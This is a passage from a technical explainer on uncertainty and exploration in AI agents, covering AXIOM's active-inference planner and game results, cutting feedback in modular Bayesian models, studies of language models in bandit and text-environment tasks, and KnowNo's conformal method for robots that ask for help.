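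If AXIOM only added clusters, its recurrent model would fill up with clusters that each describe a single event. So every 500 frames, AXIOM considers up to 2,000 pairs of these clusters and merges a pair if the merged cluster predicts rewards and movements at least as well as the separate ones on data the model generates. For example, if AXIOM has missed the ball at several points along the bottom of the screen, merging the clusters for those events lets it predict that it will also lose the ball at points where it has never missed it.

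When AXIOM merges two clusters, it adds their evidence and subtracts one copy of the prior, which would otherwise be counted twice. If each cluster has a count of 4, made up of a prior count of 1 and three events, the merged count is 4 + 4 − 1 = 7.

### Choosing actions by expected free energy

AXIOM's planner comes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both serve to reduce free energy. An agent following this theory chooses the plan π with the lowest expected free energy G. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) writes it as

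$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{E\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s \mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s \mid \pi)\big)\right]}_{\text{information gain}} - \underbrace{E\left[\ln p_C(o)\right]}_{\text{utility}}.$$

Here s is the hidden state, o is the outcome the agent will observe, and D_KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The information gain is therefore the average change in the agent's beliefs after it sees the outcome. The distribution p_C describes the agent's preferences by giving desirable outcomes high probability.

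Information gain also equals the entropy of the outcome minus its average entropy once the hidden state is known. Substituting this into the formula gives an equivalent version:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,p_C(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{E\left[H\big(p(o \mid s)\big)\right]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Risk is the distance between the outcomes the agent expects and those it prefers. Ambiguity is the noise that would remain in the outcome even if the agent knew the hidden state. (Some papers define risk over hidden states instead, including *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), and the two definitions can give different values.)

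For example, suppose the office assistant can again choose between two room-booking services. The old one works 60% of the time. The new one is equally likely to be good, working 90% of the time, or bad, working 10% of the time. The assistant's preferences give success a probability of 0.8 and failure 0.2.

| | Old service | New service |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Utility | −0.778 | −0.916 |
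| Information gain | 0 | 0.368 |
| Risk | 0.105 | 0.223 |
| Ambiguity | 0.673 | 0.325 |
| Expected free energy | 0.778 | 0.548 |

The new service is less likely to work but has the lower expected free energy, because the assistant would learn a lot from trying it about whether to use it again. The result depends on how strong the preferences are. If the preferred probability of success were 0.99, expected free energy would be 1.848 for the old service and 1.940 for the new one, so the assistant would choose the old one.

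Expected free energy differs from the value of information because it counts information as good in itself. With only one booking left, the old service is the better choice, as before, but with the preferences in the table, the formula still selects the new one.

*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) raises a related criticism. Minimising expected free energy matches the standard Bayesian policy of maximising information gain only if the posterior is exact and each plan fully determines its outcome. Otherwise the agent also favours predictable outcomes, and the two policies can lead to different choices.

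AXIOM uses a modified version. Its planner tries out 512 sequences of 32 actions in the learned model, simulates each sequence three times, and carries out the first action of the best one. It scores a sequence by

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{31} 0.99^{\,t}\,\big(\text{predicted reward}_t + 0.1 \times \text{information gain}_t\big).$$

(The paper's main text gives information gain the opposite sign, which would penalise learning, but the planning algorithm in its appendix adds it.) With a weight of 0.1, information has much less influence than in the standard formula. If a successful booking earns 1, the old service scores 0.6 and the new one scores 0.5 + 0.037 = 0.537, so AXIOM would choose the old service unless it expected the new one to lead to higher rewards later in the sequence.

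The score also covers only part of AXIOM's uncertainty. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) distinguishes information about hidden states, such as where an object is now, from information about a model's parameters. AXIOM's information gain measures only information about the parameters of the recurrent model, so the score doesn't reward actions for reducing uncertainty about an object's type or position.

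### Ten games in 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games with simple coloured shapes. Several resemble arcade classics such as Pong and Breakout. Agents gain a point for successes, such as catching a falling object, and lose a point for failures, such as a collision. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn a game, and its score included all the points it gained or lost while learning.

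The two comparison systems use neural networks. BBF learns the value of each action without a model of the game, while DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and practises in it. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
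| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 | 48 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 | −45 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, tied with the better of them in two, and lost to both in Cross and Drive. Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well in every game, but their scores contradict this. Its largest leads were in Gold and Hunt, where the rival neural networks had barely started to learn. With 100,000 steps, BBF roughly matched AXIOM's 10,000-step score in Hunt, but neither rival did so in Gold.

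Removing information gain raised the average score in eight of the ten games. The differences in Explode, Hunt, Impact and Jump are small enough to be due to chance, but those in Cross and Drive are not. Bounce is the only game with reasonable evidence that information gain helped.

In these games, AXIOM often learns the most early on from collisions, each of which loses a point. Information gain encourages it to repeat them until it can predict them well. In Explode, information gain influenced behaviour only for the first few hundred steps, after which predicted reward was the main influence.

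The result for Cross shows why the total score is a poor test of exploration. The player has to cross a road full of cars. Without information gain, AXIOM stayed off the road after a few collisions and never learned to cross, but its score of −7 was the best in the table for that game. A test of exploration would need games in which an agent that gives up early misses large rewards later. Heins and colleagues expect information gain to matter more in such games, but they did not test any.

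Merging also affected exploration in Cross. It combined the player's safe upward moves into one cluster with plenty of evidence, so moving further up the road no longer seemed informative, but hitting another car still did. Without merging, each new position had its own cluster and seemed worth visiting. How informative an action seems therefore depends on how the component has grouped its past experience. In Gold and Hunt, where AXIOM must apply what it has learned to new parts of the screen, removing merging lowered its score by about three quarters.

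### Untested calibration and outside evidence

Heins and colleagues report no calibration measure for any component. The reward probabilities would be the easiest to test, because the game reveals the actual reward at every step. AXIOM's high scores don't show that its probabilities are calibrated, since the planner only needs to rank the actions correctly.

Treating related unknowns as independent tends to make uncertainty too small, but the transition model's fixed variance of 2 is far too large to describe real movement. With that variance, a 95% interval for an object's next position would extend 2.8 units to either side of the prediction, on a screen only 2 units wide.

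The choice of games also favours AXIOM. VERSES, the company that developed it, says the games replace the quirks of Atari games with regularities that match common intuitions about physics and causes. AXIOM starts with similar assumptions, while BBF and DreamerV3 have to learn them. The results are good evidence that correct assumptions speed up learning, but weaker evidence of how AXIOM would perform in games where those assumptions fail.

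In a press release, VERSES (2025) claimed that AXIOM was up to 60% better than DreamerV3 and learned 39 times faster, and said a third party had validated the benchmark. An outside report by Soothsayer Analytics (2025), hosted on the VERSES website, covers AXIOM and the same ten games. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025), which reviews AXIOM alongside related models, describes the games as simplified versions of Atari games. Tests on games that the developers did not design would be more convincing.

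### When one component has the wrong model

Even when posteriors are calculated perfectly, a wrong model in one component can distort estimates that another component had right, because full Bayesian updating passes evidence between components in both directions.

Suppose a camera measures a ball's speed as 10, with an error variance of 1, and a sensor in the paddle measures 16. The paddle component models its measurement as the true speed plus a constant offset plus noise, and assumes that the offset and the noise each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The true speed is 10 and the offset is 6, and an offset that large is almost impossible under that assumption.

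Full updating splits the difference of 6 between the two measurements equally among the camera's error, the offset and the noise, because all three have the same variance. The estimated speed becomes 12 and the estimated offset becomes 2. The 95% interval for the speed, 10.4 to 13.6, excludes the true value, even though the camera had measured the speed correctly.

Statisticians call the remedy cutting feedback. Martyn Plummer gave it an exact definition in 2015 for a system of two modules, which *Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models* (2021) and several other papers use. Let φ be the speed, z the camera's data, η the offset and w the paddle's data. The full posterior is

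$$p(\varphi,\eta \mid z,w) = p(\varphi \mid z,w)\;p(\eta \mid \varphi,w), \qquad p(\varphi \mid z,w) \propto p(\varphi \mid z)\,p(w \mid \varphi).$$

The cut posterior drops p(w | φ), the feedback term through which the paddle's data affect the speed:

$$p_{\text{cut}}(\varphi,\eta) = p(\varphi \mid z)\;p(\eta \mid \varphi,w).$$

Uncertainty about the speed still affects the estimate of the offset, but the paddle's data no longer affect the estimate of the speed. In the example, the estimated speed stays at 10 and the estimated offset is 3. Both are closer to the truth than under full updating, and predictions of where the ball will go next improve.

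Cutting wastes information when the second model is right. If the offset has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, full updating estimates the speed with an average squared error of 0.67, compared with 1 for the camera alone. For a fixed true offset b, the average squared error of full updating is (5 + b²)/9, so it beats cutting when the offset is between −2 and 2. At an offset of 6, its average squared error is about 4.6.

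The decision therefore depends on how wrong the suspect model is likely to be. Practitioners often restrict the flow of information between modules when they trust some more than others, so *Better together?* (Jacob, Murray and colleagues, 2017) proposes criteria for choosing between the full model and a modular one. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) gives other reasons for cutting feedback, including easier computation and the freedom to develop modules separately.

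Computation can also become harder, because the second factor in the cut posterior requires dividing by p(w | φ), which depends on φ and often has no simple formula. *Modularized Bayesian analyses and cutting feedback in likelihood-free inference* (2022) describes existing methods for this as computationally intensive. Some statistical software offers a simple cut function, but *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (2022) reports Plummer's finding that the function's result can depend on a technical setting of the sampling algorithm. With more than two modules, the developer also has to decide which ones may influence which. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (2022) orders the modules and lets each learn only from its own data and from the modules before it.

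AXIOM already omits much of the feedback that full updating would include. Its identity model infers an object's type from colour and shape alone, so a bad model of movement can't corrupt the types. The slot model does use the transition model's prediction as its starting estimate of an object's next position, but the transition model's large fixed variance gives that prediction almost no weight. If an object covers 100 pixels and their positions have a variance of 0.01 around its centre, the pixels outweigh the prediction by at least 20,000 to 1.

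This separation can hurt AXIOM's performance when a game's appearance changes. When Heins and colleagues changed the colours of all objects after 5,000 steps, performance often dropped because the identity model treated familiar objects as new types. The objects still moved as before, which was good evidence that they were the same, but the identity model does not use movement. Making the identity model ignore colour prevented the drop in games such as Explode, where shape is enough to tell the objects apart. Ignoring colour made no difference in Hunt, where rewards and obstacles have the same shape.

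## Choosing between options with unknown payoffs: do language models explore?

AXIOM's game scores were a poor test of exploration. Researchers usually study exploration in a much simpler setting, the bandit task. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose.

The usual score is regret, the expected reward that the agent loses by not choosing the best option every time:

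$$R_T = T\mu^* - E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\right].$$

T is the number of trials, μ* is the average payoff of the best option, and μ_{a_t} is the average payoff of the option chosen on trial t. If two options pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, an agent that always chooses the worse one has a regret of 5 after 50 trials.

An agent that never explores can get stuck on the worse option. Suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent tries each once, then always chooses the one with the better record. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance that the better option fails on its only try while the worse one succeeds. The agent then never returns to the better option, because that option's record stays at 0% while the other's, which includes a success, always stays above 0%.

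### Two rules for exploring

The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) avoids this by giving rarely tried options a bonus. It chooses the option with the highest value of

$$\text{average payoff so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where t is the number of the trial and n is how often the agent has tried that option. Suppose that at t = 42 the agent has tried one option 40 times, with an average of 0.6, and another twice, with an average of 0.5. The first scores 0.6 + 0.43 = 1.03 and the second 0.5 + 1.93 = 2.43, so the agent tries the second. If the second option's average stayed at 0.5, the agent would try it about 25 more times before returning to the first. Many researchers use a smaller bonus, which makes the rule explore less.

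Thompson sampling, which the router in an earlier example used to choose between two agents, instead uses a posterior over each option's payoff rate. It draws one rate at random from each posterior and chooses the option with the highest draw. With uniform priors and the same two records, it would choose the second option 36% of the time, and less often as evidence accumulates that the second option is worse.

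Both rules direct exploration at what the agent knows least about. Random switching also produces varied choices, but it doesn't target what the agent knows least about. Developers often try to get variety from a language model by raising its sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. If a model gives option B a probability of 0.05 at temperature 1, raising the temperature to 2 increases this to about 0.19. The increase is the same whether the model has tried B twice or 40 times. An experimenter can distinguish directed exploration from random switching by checking whether the agent favours the less-tried of two options with equal win rates, and whether it also switches after wins.

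An experimenter can make the task more or less uncertain in several ways, most importantly by changing the gap between the payoffs. With success rates of 0.75 and 0.25, about six tries of each option are enough for the gap to reach two standard errors. With 0.6 and 0.5, it takes about 200 tries of each. Low reward rates also make early results misleading, since an option that pays a quarter of the time has about a one in three chance of paying nothing in its first four tries. More trials make early information more valuable, as in the room-booking example. The names of the options also matter, at least to a language model, because they can suggest which one is best before the first trial.

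### Language models in simple bandits

In 2024 Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether language models can explore using only the record of past trials in their prompt. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports that only one of the 2024 study's 32 prompt designs produced robust exploration. It used GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and a summary of past results prepared by a separate program.

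In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on a choice between two planets that might hold gold. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 trials. The models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason before choosing.

When both planets paid 25% of the time, the models almost always started with Planet X and then rarely switched. At temperature 0, DeepSeek made at least 80% of its choices on one planet in 97% of runs, compared with 95% for Gemini and 90% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. Averages over runs hide this pattern. At temperature 1, DeepSeek chose each planet half the time overall, but in most runs it stuck to one. Sticking to one planet didn't reduce the models' rewards, because every strategy has zero regret when payoffs are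 equal.

When Planet X paid 75% of the time and Planet Y 25%, the models did almost as well as an agent that always chose X, which would collect about 75 rewards. Gemini collected 74.2 at temperature 0 and GPT-4.1 collected 73.2. Wang and colleagues criticise the models for rarely rechecking Y, but there is little reason to recheck when the gap is this large. A bigger problem is that the models tended to choose X first, so the test doesn't show whether they would have found the better planet if it had been Y.

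Raising the temperature to 2 made Gemini switch after 51% of losses, but also after 32% of wins, and its rewards fell to 50.1. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, which earn nothing and which they put at around 2%. That rate is too low to explain the whole drop. Gemini still chose the better planet 65% of the time, which would have earned about 57 rewards if its other answers had been valid choices of Y. Invalid answers were probably much more common than 2% in this condition, so some of the apparent exploration was a failure to follow the answer format.

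To explain the rigidity, Wang and colleagues fitted a standard learning model from psychology. After each payoff r, it moves the estimated value V of the chosen option part of the way towards r:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + A\,(r - V).$$

A is the learning rate, and a second parameter sets how strongly the choice follows the difference in value. The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22 when the payoffs were equal, and the second parameter reached its upper limit of 5. But these values don't fit the behaviour well. If one planet has a value of 0.25 and the other 0, a setting of 5 still implies a 22% chance of switching, far more than the 3% observed. The language models may tend to repeat their last choice, which the fitted model leaves out. Wang and colleagues suggest adding this tendency in future work.

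### When the names of the options mislead

A language model reads the names of its options, which a conventional bandit algorithm doesn't use. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested how much the names matter, using three options that paid 75, 50 and 25. In the simplest version the payoffs had no noise, so trying each option once was enough to identify the best.

The options were named with either random strings or words that suggested an order. Some of these words stated the rank ("Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest"), while others implied it to anyone who knew the subject, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" in a farming version. In the misleading condition, the best and worst options swapped names. The table shows regret in a version about recommending clothes, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

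| Model | Random names | Rank names: helpful | Rank names: misleading | Subject names: helpful | Subject names: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

UCB's regret was 0.15 whatever the options were called. With helpful names, Qwen and OLMo had lower regret than UCB because they went straight to the best option. With misleading rank names, OLMo chose the worst option on every turn. Gemini usually tried all three options early, but misleading subject names still raised its regret to 0.56.

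Using the names can be rational. A model that treats "Highest" as reliable information from the user has a reason not to test that label, even after a payoff of 25, because it hasn't seen the other options' payoffs. The subject names are a fairer test because the user hasn't claimed that one item of clothing will do better than another. Each condition had only 10 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain the largest effects.

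The models also explored much more when payoffs were negative, unless they were already trying every option. Subtracting 100 from every payoff made them negative (−25, −50 and −75) but kept the differences between options the same. Austin and colleagues think the models compare a payoff with the scale they expect from their training text, so that any positive number looks like success.

A warning about misleading names and an instruction to explore together made the models try more options. This usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised regret when they were helpful. A developer would need to know which case applies before adding the warning.

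### Choosing which agent to trust

The options can also be other agents. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model had to delegate each simple arithmetic question to one of two peers. Peer A was right 60% of the time and peer B 50%. Before each choice, the prompt listed how often the model had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right. It also included a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

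Choi and colleagues ran this experiment 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, with 50 rounds per run. All three models tended to commit to one peer within a few rounds and then ask it nearly every time. In some runs, they had chosen the worse peer. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two but still often settled too early.

With so small a gap, models can be expected to choose the worse peer in some runs. Even after 25 questions to each peer, the worse one would look better about a quarter of the time. The stronger evidence is that the models stopped testing early, and that Qwen sometimes chose badly even when the gap was large. It gave nearly all the questions to a peer that was right 10% of the time instead of one that was right 50% of the time.

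In a further experiment, Choi and colleagues tested whether the model fails because it lacks a good exploration rule or because it doesn't follow the one it has. They gave Qwen two peers with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and varied the help it received. Lock-in here means choosing the worse peer in most of the last ten rounds.

| Who applies UCB | Lock-in on the worse peer | Regret |
|---|---|---|
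| Nobody (ordinary prompt) | 50.0% | 20.0 |
| Qwen, from the formula in its prompt | 23.3% | 13.5 |
| A calculator works out the scores and Qwen chooses | 0% | 9.9 |
| The algorithm alone | 0% | 9.8 |

With the ordinary prompt, Qwen did no better than an agent that picks a peer by coin toss and never switches. The formula helped, but Qwen could not apply it reliably. When a calculator supplied the scores, Qwen chose almost as well as the algorithm. Qwen is a small model from 2024, so stronger models may well be able to do the arithmetic themselves.

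### Exploring a whole environment

Most agents have far more than a few options. An agent in an unfamiliar building or computer system has to find out which places, objects and actions exist. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measures this with exploration checkpoint coverage. For each environment, the researchers list facts a good explorer should discover, such as a reachable room or a container that opens, and calculate the share the agent finds.

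Each model explored three text environments for up to 100 steps without a task: the simulated household ALFWorld, a science simulation and a crafting game. The researchers then gave the knowledge from this exploration to a fixed model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how its success on tasks changed.

| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
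| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |

This is the best evidence that stronger models explore more. In the science simulation, Claude and Llama both used about 98 steps, but Claude reached 89% of the checkpoints and Llama 34%, so Claude's lead doesn't come only from continuing for longer. The gain in task success is weaker evidence about exploration, since a stronger model probably also writes a more useful summary of what it found.

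Training on tasks made both Qwen models worse at exploring. The trained Qwen2.5-7B stopped after about 9 steps on average, down from about 50 before training. This makes sense because rewards for finishing a task don't reinforce exploration beyond what the task requires.

Coverage measures how much an agent finds but not why it looked where it did. An agent that opens every door in order could score well without any estimate of what it doesn't know. That strategy may be good enough in a small environment, but in a large one the agent would have to choose where to look.

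*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents *Task2Quiz*, a test in which agents answer questions about an environment after working in it. The test has 30 text-game environments, 224 tasks and 1,967 questions. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed 34% and answered 59% correctly. Task completion is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent has learned about its environment.

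GPT-5.1 answered 63% of questions about where things were, but only 36% of those about hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked. An agent can discover such properties only by testing the objects. Liu and colleagues conclude that a lack of exploration is the main bottleneck.

Liu and colleagues' scoring doesn't support this conclusion well. If an agent never did what was needed to discover an answer, the test marks the question as unanswerable rather than penalising the agent. They explain that the scores for each type of question are meant to reflect reasoning or memory, given enough exposure, rather than a failure to explore. The scoring may even favour agents that explore little, because they face more questions for which the right answer is that they can't know, which could partly explain Qwen's high score. A direct count of how many answers each agent had a chance to discover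 would be better evidence.

### Remedies

Developers can train a model to explore, change how it selects actions, or let an algorithm make the choice.

Ye and colleagues trained models to explore by rewarding coverage. The model explores the same environment several times, and training reinforces the attempts with above-average coverage. They mixed this with ordinary task training, using five task runs for every exploration run. Averaged over the three environments, Qwen3-4B's success rate was 73.9% with task training alone and 77.2% with mixed training. It rose to 79.5% when the model with mixed training could also explore before receiving the task. Exploring first didn't help the model trained only on tasks, which scored 73.5%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.4% with task training alone, 70.9% with mixed training, and 73.1% with mixed training when it could explore first.

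Among failed runs, the share of repeated actions also fell from 63% to 25% after training, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from 0% to 20%. But part of the benefit of the separate exploration phase comes from the extra steps it uses. The method also needs a list of checkpoints for every training environment, which is easy to produce for a text game but hard for a real office.

DORA Explorer, the method from Gurjar and colleagues, requires no training. At each step the model first decides whether to explore. If so, it lists 20 possible actions, and the program removes those it has already tried in the same situation. Each remaining action gets a score s, which is high if the model gives all its tokens a high and even probability. The program then picks an action with

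$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda s_a}}{\sum_{b} e^{\lambda s_b}}.$$

With λ at 0, every action on the list is equally likely. For three actions with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, a λ of 10 gives the first a probability of 0.95. Unlike temperature, λ affects the choice between whole actions, so it can't garble a command by changing one word.

Gurjar and colleagues first tested it on a bandit with five options, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. λ rose on a fixed schedule, so the system explored early and exploited later. These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B over 500 trials.

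| Method | Regret | Choices of the best option | Runs that never chose it in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 90.0 | 10% | 90% |
| Temperature 1 | 86.9 | 13% | 85% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 68% | 0% |
| DORA | 28.7 | 70% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 74% | 0% |
| UCB | 17.6 | 82% | 1% |

Raising the temperature to 1.5 also achieves most of the improvement over temperature 0. Random switching can reduce regret a lot in a simple bandit because it gets the model to try every option. It fails when actions are longer. In TextWorld, a set of text games about cooking, Llama's score fell from 39% at temperature 0 to 0% at 1.5, while DORA scored 45%.

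Across several sets of text games, DORA usually beat the best prompting method. In TextWorld, it raised scores from 31% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 62% to 74% for Mistral Small and from 67% to 71% for Llama-3.1 70B. It did not help in Jericho, a collection of long games written by people, where every method scored below 6%. Picking at random from the same list of actions did worse than an ordinary prompt, so the choice of action matters as well as the variety. DORA needs token probabilities, which most commercial models don't provide.

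The third option takes the choice away from the language model. MACE, which Choi and colleagues propose for groups of agents, selects a peer with a version of UCB that takes the situation into account:

$$\text{index} = \hat\theta^{\top}x + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A^{-1}x}.$$

Here x describes the possible exchange, including the peer's past performance and how much its answer differs from the agent's own. The first term is the predicted benefit of asking that peer. The second is a bonus, weighted by α, that is large when this exchange is unlike past exchanges with the peer, which A summarises.

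MACE chose peers with lower regret than random selection when ten agents held different parts of the evidence for HotpotQA questions. Agents prompted to balance exploration and exploitation when choosing their own peers did worse than random selection. In another test, on GPQA science questions, GPT-5 asked the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B, rather than either of the other two models, in 294 of 297 exchanges. However, MACE learns from whether answers are correct, and a working system often can't check this.

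### Confidence and exploration together

The strongest models in these experiments are probably GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025. Claude's coverage suggests that newer models may explore much better than the small ones that most remedies target. The evidence from the bandits is weaker, because GPT-5 was only somewhat better than GPT-4 and the single-token test allowed no reasoning.

None of these studies measured calibration and exploration in the same runs. DORA comes closest, because it uses token probabilities as a sign of confidence, but Gurjar and colleagues didn't test whether those probabilities were calibrated for this purpose.

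Measuring both a model's stated uncertainty and its choices would help explain why it stops exploring. Before each choice, the model could state an interval for each option's payoff rate. Suppose the options are peers it can ask, and it has tried one 20 times and another once, then never asks the second again. If it gives the second peer an interval of 0.45 to 0.55, it is overconfident, and better calibration might fix the problem. If it gives an interval of 0.05 to 0.95 and still doesn't ask, its stated uncertainty is reasonable but doesn't affect its choice. The developer would then need to change how the system chooses, for instance by passing the intervals to an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule.

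## Robots that ask for help when an instruction is ambiguous

A robot that doesn't know which option the user wants can ask, which is often faster and safer than trying the options out. The best-known method for deciding when to ask is KnowNo (short for "know when you don't know"), which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*. It uses conformal prediction to turn a language model's confidences into a short list of possible actions. The robot carries out the action if there is only one on the list, and asks a person to choose if there are more.

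### From a list of actions to a question

The language model receives a text description of the scene and the instruction, and proposes four different next actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then picks one of the five by its letter, and the probability of each letter serves as the confidence in that option. Scoring whole sentences would work less well, because a sentence's probability falls with its length. In a test with vague numbers, such as "move a few blocks", the options varied a lot in length. The robot asked for help every time when whole sentences were scored, compared with 79% of the time when letters were scored.

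Suppose a user says "put the bowl in the microwave", and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

| Option | Confidence |
|---|---|
| A. Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 |
| B. Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.36 |
| C. Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.09 |
| D. Put the sponge in the microwave | 0.03 |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.04 |

The developer sets the threshold using 400 held-out scenes in which the right action is known. For a target of 85%, the threshold is roughly the 44th lowest of the model's 400 confidences in the right actions. This keeps the right action on the list in about 89% of new scenes on average. The 4-point margin is needed because the 400 scenes may be unrepresentative, and it leaves only a 1% chance that the true rate is below 85%.

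If the threshold is 0.20, options A and B pass, and the robot asks which bowl the user means. If the user had said "the plastic bowl", option A might have had a confidence of 0.93 and been the only one to pass, so the robot would have acted without asking. With a worse model, the threshold might have to be 0.05. Option C would then pass too, and the question would include a pointless choice.

### From one step to a whole plan

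Meeting the target at each step doesn't guarantee meeting it over a whole plan, because the chances of a miss add up. The steps also aren't exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole plans. Each held-out example is a complete task, and its score is the model's lowest confidence in the right action at any step:

$$f(\text{plan}) = \min_t f(\text{right action at step } t).$$

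A plan's score is its lowest confidence, so a plan with confidences of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 scores 0.3. The developer uses these scores to set one threshold, which applies at every step. The lowest confidence passes the threshold exactly when all of them do, so the target rate applies to the whole plan. The developer builds the held-out plans as if the robot did everything right at earlier steps. The target rate still holds in use, because the robot does act correctly, with help where necessary, until a list first omits the right action, and the method already counts that as a failure.

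If the steps are independent, a 75% target for a three-step plan requires about 91% at each step. Meeting this higher target requires a lower threshold, so the robot asks more questions. If several actions would be acceptable, the guarantee also requires the person to choose the acceptable one that the model ranked highest.

### Tests in simulation and on real robots

In simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls. The instructions were vague about an object's name ("the receptacle"), a number ("a few blocks") or a position ("next to the green bowl"). KnowNo stayed closer to the 85% target overall than any baseline. It asked for help in 18% of cases with vague names, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers.

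The main baseline, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a chosen level. In the tests on real robots, Ren and colleagues tuned that level so that Simple Set would choose the right plan as often as KnowNo. One robot sorted toy food over several steps according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target of 75%. Another did single-step tasks in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The kitchen instructions included unclear pronouns and potentially unsafe requests, such as the one about the bowl.

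| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set to reach the same success rate, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. In the kitchen test (without the physical robot), replacing Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 as the language model left the rate of correct plans at 87% but raised the help rate to 86%. GPT-3.5 was biased toward the letters D and E regardless of the options they stood for, and KnowNo compensated for its poor confidence scores by asking for help more often.

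### Why success and help rate belong together

A robot that always asks for help and lists every option will choose the right plan whenever the person answers correctly, so its success rate doesn't show whether it can recognise ambiguity.

Ren and colleagues did not compare KnowNo with a robot that asks for help at random, which would be a harder comparison. Without help, the kitchen robot chose the right plan 62% of the time. If it asked in a random share h of the scenes and listed all five options, it would be right in 0.62 + 0.38h of all scenes. It would match KnowNo's 87% at h = 0.66, almost the same as KnowNo's help rate of 67%. The sorting test gives a similar result, with help rates of 59% for random asking and 58% for KnowNo. The comparison is slightly unfair to KnowNo because its lists are shorter, with just under three options per question in the kitchen, and sometimes omit the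 right action. But these figures don't show that KnowNo's confidences helped it choose when to ask.

The help rate alone can mislead too, since a good robot should ask often if most of its instructions are ambiguous. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) therefore measures how often a robot asks about a clear task and how often it is wrong when it acts without asking.

### Fewer needless questions

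A robot that considers safety wouldn't find the request about the bowl ambiguous, because metal doesn't belong in a microwave. Liang and colleagues try to give the planner this kind of reasoning. They show a language model 400 tasks for which people have marked the valid actions, and have it explain why those actions are valid. For a new task, the planner retrieves the three most similar examples and reasons in the same way before it answers. It can then either list the valid actions directly or use conformal prediction, as KnowNo does.

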